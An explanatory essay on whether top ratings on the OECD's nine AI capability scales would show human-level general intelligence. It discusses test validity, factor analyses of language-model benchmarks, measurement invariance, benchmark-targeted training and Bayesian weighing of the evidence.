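Psychologists often make inferences like this. They cannot observe anxiety directly, so they ask people questions and interpret the answers. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that psychologists should support such a measure by checking whether its scores relate to other observations as theory predicts. For example, people waiting for an operation should score higher for anxiety than people on holiday. Samuel Messick later emphasised that psychologists have to justify the interpretation of a score, not just the test. A spelling test may be good evidence that someone can spell but poor evidence that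 they can write a story. Michael Kane recommended setting out the interpretation as an explicit argument from test result to conclusion, so that critics can examine each assumption.

For the robot, the argument could run as follows:

1. The robot has reached the top level on all nine scales.
2. Its ratings mean the same as they would for a person.
3. A system with these nine abilities at this level also has any other abilities that general intelligence requires.
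4. The robot can use its abilities together, including on tasks that are new to it.
5. Therefore, the robot has human-level general intelligence.

Correct ratings establish only that the robot has reached the top levels. The minister needs separate evidence for the other assumptions.

### Why a few tests reveal so much about a person

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests. A single general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

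A psychologist can therefore learn something about abilities she hasn't tested. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at *r*, and a man's average on *n* tests is *m* standard deviations above the mean. The best prediction of his score on one more test, in standard deviations above the mean, is

*n* × *r* × *m* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If a person averages one standard deviation above the mean on nine tests, and any two of the ten tests have a correlation of 0.5, his predicted score on the tenth is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, he has about an 89% chance of being above average on that test. If the abilities were unrelated, his chance would be 50% however well he had done on the other nine.

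Human abilities are correlated, probably in part because they develop in the same brain and benefit from the same good health and schooling. Engineers, however, can build one ability without the others, as they did with the pocket calculator, which is better than any accountant at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers can check whether abilities are correlated across language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. Each benchmark might measure a separate, unrelated ability, or a single general factor might explain everything the benchmarks have in common.

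Two early studies differed on how language models' abilities group together. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which means predicting the next word. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models. Ilić and Gignac, with a much larger sample, expected to find four groups of abilities from CHC theory but found a strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

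Later studies also found a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, 19 of which had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. Kearns (2026) used the largest sample, in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

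| Study | Models | Tests | Main factors and the variation they explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%), reasoning (17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor (66%) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | General factor (75%) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | General factor (90%) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | Largest of five factors (72%) |

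Kearns's percentage is a share of the variation the tests have in common, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also reports one factor that explains almost 70% of the variation, though its analysis supports up to three factors.

Scores on different tests are more strongly correlated among language models than among people. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the average correlation among models was 0.73. One reason for the stronger correlation is that many AI benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck. On the six shortest tests, the average was 0.63.

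Newer and larger models also tend to be better at almost everything, which can raise the correlations between their scores. Similarly, if a school tested pupils aged five to fifteen together, taller pupils would tend to spell better, because both height and spelling improve with age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Kearns controlled for model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as in people.

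Kearns argues that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. However, it also lost its dominance when Kearns replaced the assumed straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, and that change alone was enough. The two largest factors then explained 41% and 37% of the shared variation, and adding model size to the calculation barely changed these figures. The original factor's dominance may therefore be due as much to the straight-line assumption as to size.

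A general factor doesn't have to be a single faculty, either. Krakauer discusses the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. Sales of cakes and pancakes would both fall if a town ran out of eggs, but no single ingredient makes up both. Shared training data could similarly cause language models' scores on different tests to correlate.

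These studies give the minister some reason to expect that a language model with high scores on many written tests will do well on another one, but they are much weaker evidence about a robot. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, which is partly why they avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence". Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their scores on one test, a set of picture puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09.

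Correlations also can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. If none of the 591 models could remember a conversation from the day before, they would all score zero on a test of it, and the general factor would look just as strong. The factor would also look strong in a group of very weak models, because it describes how scores vary together, not how high they are. A psychologist can therefore find "general intelligence" in the statistical sense in language models without implying that any of them is at human level.

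The pattern may also be changing. Among the four newest models in one of Krakauer's comparisons, the general factor's share was 64%, compared with 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024. This might mean that models that reason step by step are developing more distinct strengths, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word.

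A very strong general factor would support the minister's inference but weaken the case for having nine scales. Kearns explains that tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities. If two mathematics tests correlate no more strongly with each other than with a history test, researchers have little reason to say that the mathematics tests measure mathematical ability specifically.

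### Whether a rating means the same for a machine

An assessor can fairly compare people with machines only if the test measures the same thing in both. This condition is measurement invariance, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes it as necessary for any valid comparison between populations. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formal definition:

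F(*x* | *w*, *v*) = F(*x* | *w*)

Here *x* is the score, *w* is the true ability, *v* is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Among test-takers with the same true ability, scores should have the same distribution in every group.

Suppose people's scores on a reasoning test are, on average, 50 plus 10 times their reasoning ability. A language model with no reasoning ability would score 80, because it memorized many of the answers in training, and it gains only 5 points per unit of ability. A person who scores 90 has an ability of 4, but a model with the same score has an ability of only 2.

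Most of the direct research on this concerns personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that three language models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite on a standard personality questionnaire. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes pointed the opposite way. These results don't carry over directly to tests of ability, where a model has to give correct answers rather than describe itself.

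The neuropsychological tests of Haznitrama and colleagues are more relevant. In one of them, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so they lost points mostly by forgetting. Several models scored almost zero on the hardest picture version even though they always had the record, so they had trouble using information they already had.

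Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same versions of the tests were difficult for people and models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. The other eight models' patterns of difficulty were either unrelated to people's or reversed, meaning that a model tended to do relatively well where people did badly. The human sample was very small, but the results suggest that equal scores can reflect different abilities.

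Measurement invariance matters less if the minister only wants to know whether the robot can do what level 5 describes. If the robot can safely help any patient dress, the hospital doesn't need it to do this the way a nurse does. Invariance matters more when the minister uses the rating to predict what else the robot can do. A nurse who can dress a frightened patient can probably also tell when a visitor is upsetting him, but the same rating may not justify that prediction for the robot.

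### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, would object that the nine ratings mostly measure skill. According to Krakauer's summary of his argument, developers can make a system skilled by training it on enough data, without giving it any general ability to reason.

Two robots could both reach level 5 for manipulation even if one learned to fold a shirt after watching someone do it twice and the other needed 200,000 attempts in a simulator. They now fold shirts equally well, but if they had to fold kimonos, the first may need an afternoon to adapt and the second another month in the simulator.

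Some of the OECD's top levels partly answer this objection because they include learning. A system at level 5 for language can learn any language from a small amount of data, so a developer couldn't reach that level just by training the system on the languages in the test. The top level for manipulation is more open to the objection because it concerns how well a robot works and in which environments. An assessor could add unfamiliar tasks, allow the robot only as much practice as a person would need, and record how quickly it improves.

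Even then, Chollet and the OECD might disagree about whether to call a robot intelligent if it learns slowly but can already do almost everything people do. More accurate ratings wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it would be about what "intelligence" means.

### Training for the scales

If a top rating became valuable, companies would train their systems to get one. Krakauer points out that AI developers already optimise their models for known benchmarks, and that traditional psychological testing lacks this feedback loop.

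Training for the scales could weaken the inference even if every rating remained correct. Suppose that systems at level 5 on all nine scales can usually settle a quarrel between two children, although no scale mentions it. A company trains its robot separately on each activity in the level descriptions. The robot can do all of them, so it deserves its ratings, but it can't settle a quarrel because the company had no reason to teach it to. A minister who relied on the usual pattern would wrongly expect that it could.

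Still, training for a broad test can be a good way to gain a broad ability. A medical student who prepares for her exams by learning medicine isn't cheating. The more varied the activities in the level descriptions, the less a company can gain from shortcuts.

Assessors could check for shortcuts by writing new tasks after the company has finished training. Half the tasks would fit the level descriptions and half would fall outside them, and people would find both halves equally hard. If the robot completed 95% of the tasks that fit the descriptions but only 60% of the others, its ratings would be a poor guide to its other abilities.

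### Using several abilities at once

The robot might have all nine abilities but fail when a task requires several at the same time. The OECD notes that some of its scales show how hard it can be to integrate narrow, lower-level capabilities into a system that performs well in general. Nine abilities form 502 groups of two or more, and separate ratings don't show which of these groups the robot can use together.

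A childminder making lunch has to watch a pan of pasta, follow one child's story about school and notice that another has found the scissors. She has to decide within a second that the scissors matter more than the pan. A robot could pass separate tests of vision, conversation, planning and movement but still attend to the pan instead of the scissors.

One result from Haznitrama and colleagues may be an example of this problem. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on the box test when it had only pictures, and 0.99 when it also had the same information as text. It could evidently do the reasoning, so its trouble was either in reading the pictures or in reasoning from what it saw in them. Only the second would be a failure to combine abilities, and the scores don't show which it was.

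This objection is weaker against the OECD's scales than against the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, because two of the OECD's scales, robotic intelligence and social interaction, draw on several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities one by one so that a system can't use a strength to get around a weakness. This makes it easier to find out what a system lacks, but harder to tell whether its abilities work together.

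### People who would not reach the top

A system may also not need to reach the top level on every scale to have general intelligence. Stephen Hawking worked on the physics of black holes for decades while almost completely paralysed, and he would have been near the bottom of the OECD's manipulation scale. A blind lawyer can't reach level 5 for vision. Both are still clear examples of general intelligence.

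Removing the physical scales would solve only part of this problem. The test of Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't cover dexterity, but the blind lawyer would still lose the 10% for vision and more for the visual parts of working memory, so she would fall short of the 100% required for AGI.

Defenders of the frameworks could reply that "human-level" refers to the range of abilities found across humanity, not to any one person's abilities. This fits the OECD's description of AGI as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. But it makes the benchmark much more demanding than being as intelligent as a person, which is what many people would take "human-level" to mean.

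An all-scales rule is therefore more informative when a system passes than when it fails. Passing is evidence of general intelligence, while failing shows that the system lacks some human ability, which is also true of Hawking and the lawyer. If the minister treats a 3 for manipulation as proof that a robot isn't generally intelligent, she must conclude the same about Hawking.

A low rating can still be more worrying in a machine than in a person. The lawyer's colleagues know that she can't see and have plenty of evidence that her reasoning is excellent. When a robot gets a low rating for vision, it may have a poor camera or be bad at reasoning about space in general. An assessor could describe the same scenes in words and see whether the robot then solves the problems. If it does, the low vision rating is much weaker evidence against its general intelligence.

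### Two ways to read "all aspects"

The strength of the minister's argument also depends on how she reads "all aspects" in the definition of level 5. Taken literally, the phrase means that the robot lacks no part of human language, problem solving or any of the other seven abilities. If those nine abilities together cover human intelligence, her conclusion is true almost by definition. She wouldn't have to worry about untested abilities, because each would be an aspect of one of the nine. However, no expert could confirm such a rating, since nobody can list every aspect of an ability.

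The OECD could instead count 200 chosen activities per scale as "all aspects", and experts could test all 1,800 and publish the results. But the robot might fail at the next activity somebody thought of, so the minister would again need evidence about its untested abilities and how well its abilities work together. Top ratings under the literal definition would show general intelligence, but nobody can test whether a robot has earned them, and top ratings based on the list would not be enough to show it.

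Random sampling would narrow this gap. The OECD could record what 10,000 people from different walks of life do during an ordinary week and draw situations at random from the records. If the robot handled 300 of them without failing, the assessors could be about 95% confident that it would fail in no more than 1% of the recorded situations, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. The sample could include situations that no expert would have thought to list, but it would probably miss rare emergencies. An ordinary week also may not require everything that general intelligence includes.

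### How strong the evidence would be

It would be unfair to reject the OECD's benchmark only because it falls short of proof, since psychologists don't have proof about people either. A psychologist who concludes from two hours of tests that a girl is ready to skip a school year is relying on a small sample of what the girl can do, and is sometimes wrong.

The best defence of the frameworks is that a perfect profile could be strong evidence of general intelligence. How strong depends on how often machines without general intelligence would get one. Suppose the minister initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is generally intelligent. She estimates that a generally intelligent robot would have a 60% chance of a perfect profile, because some would have clumsy hands or poor eyesight, and that any other robot would have a 5% chance. After seeing nine 5s, she should raise her estimate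 to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

The variety of the scales is one reason the 5% figure is so low. A company might find a shortcut to convincing conversation, but it would need many different shortcuts to get top ratings for research, housework and care of the sick as well.

If the minister learns that the company trained the robot for the scales, she might judge that a robot without general intelligence would have a 30% chance of a perfect profile. Her estimate that the robot has general intelligence would then be only 33%. She could order tests of abilities outside the scales, using tasks the company has never seen. If a generally intelligent robot would pass those tests 90% of the time and any other robot 20% of the time, a pass would bring her estimate back up to about 69%.
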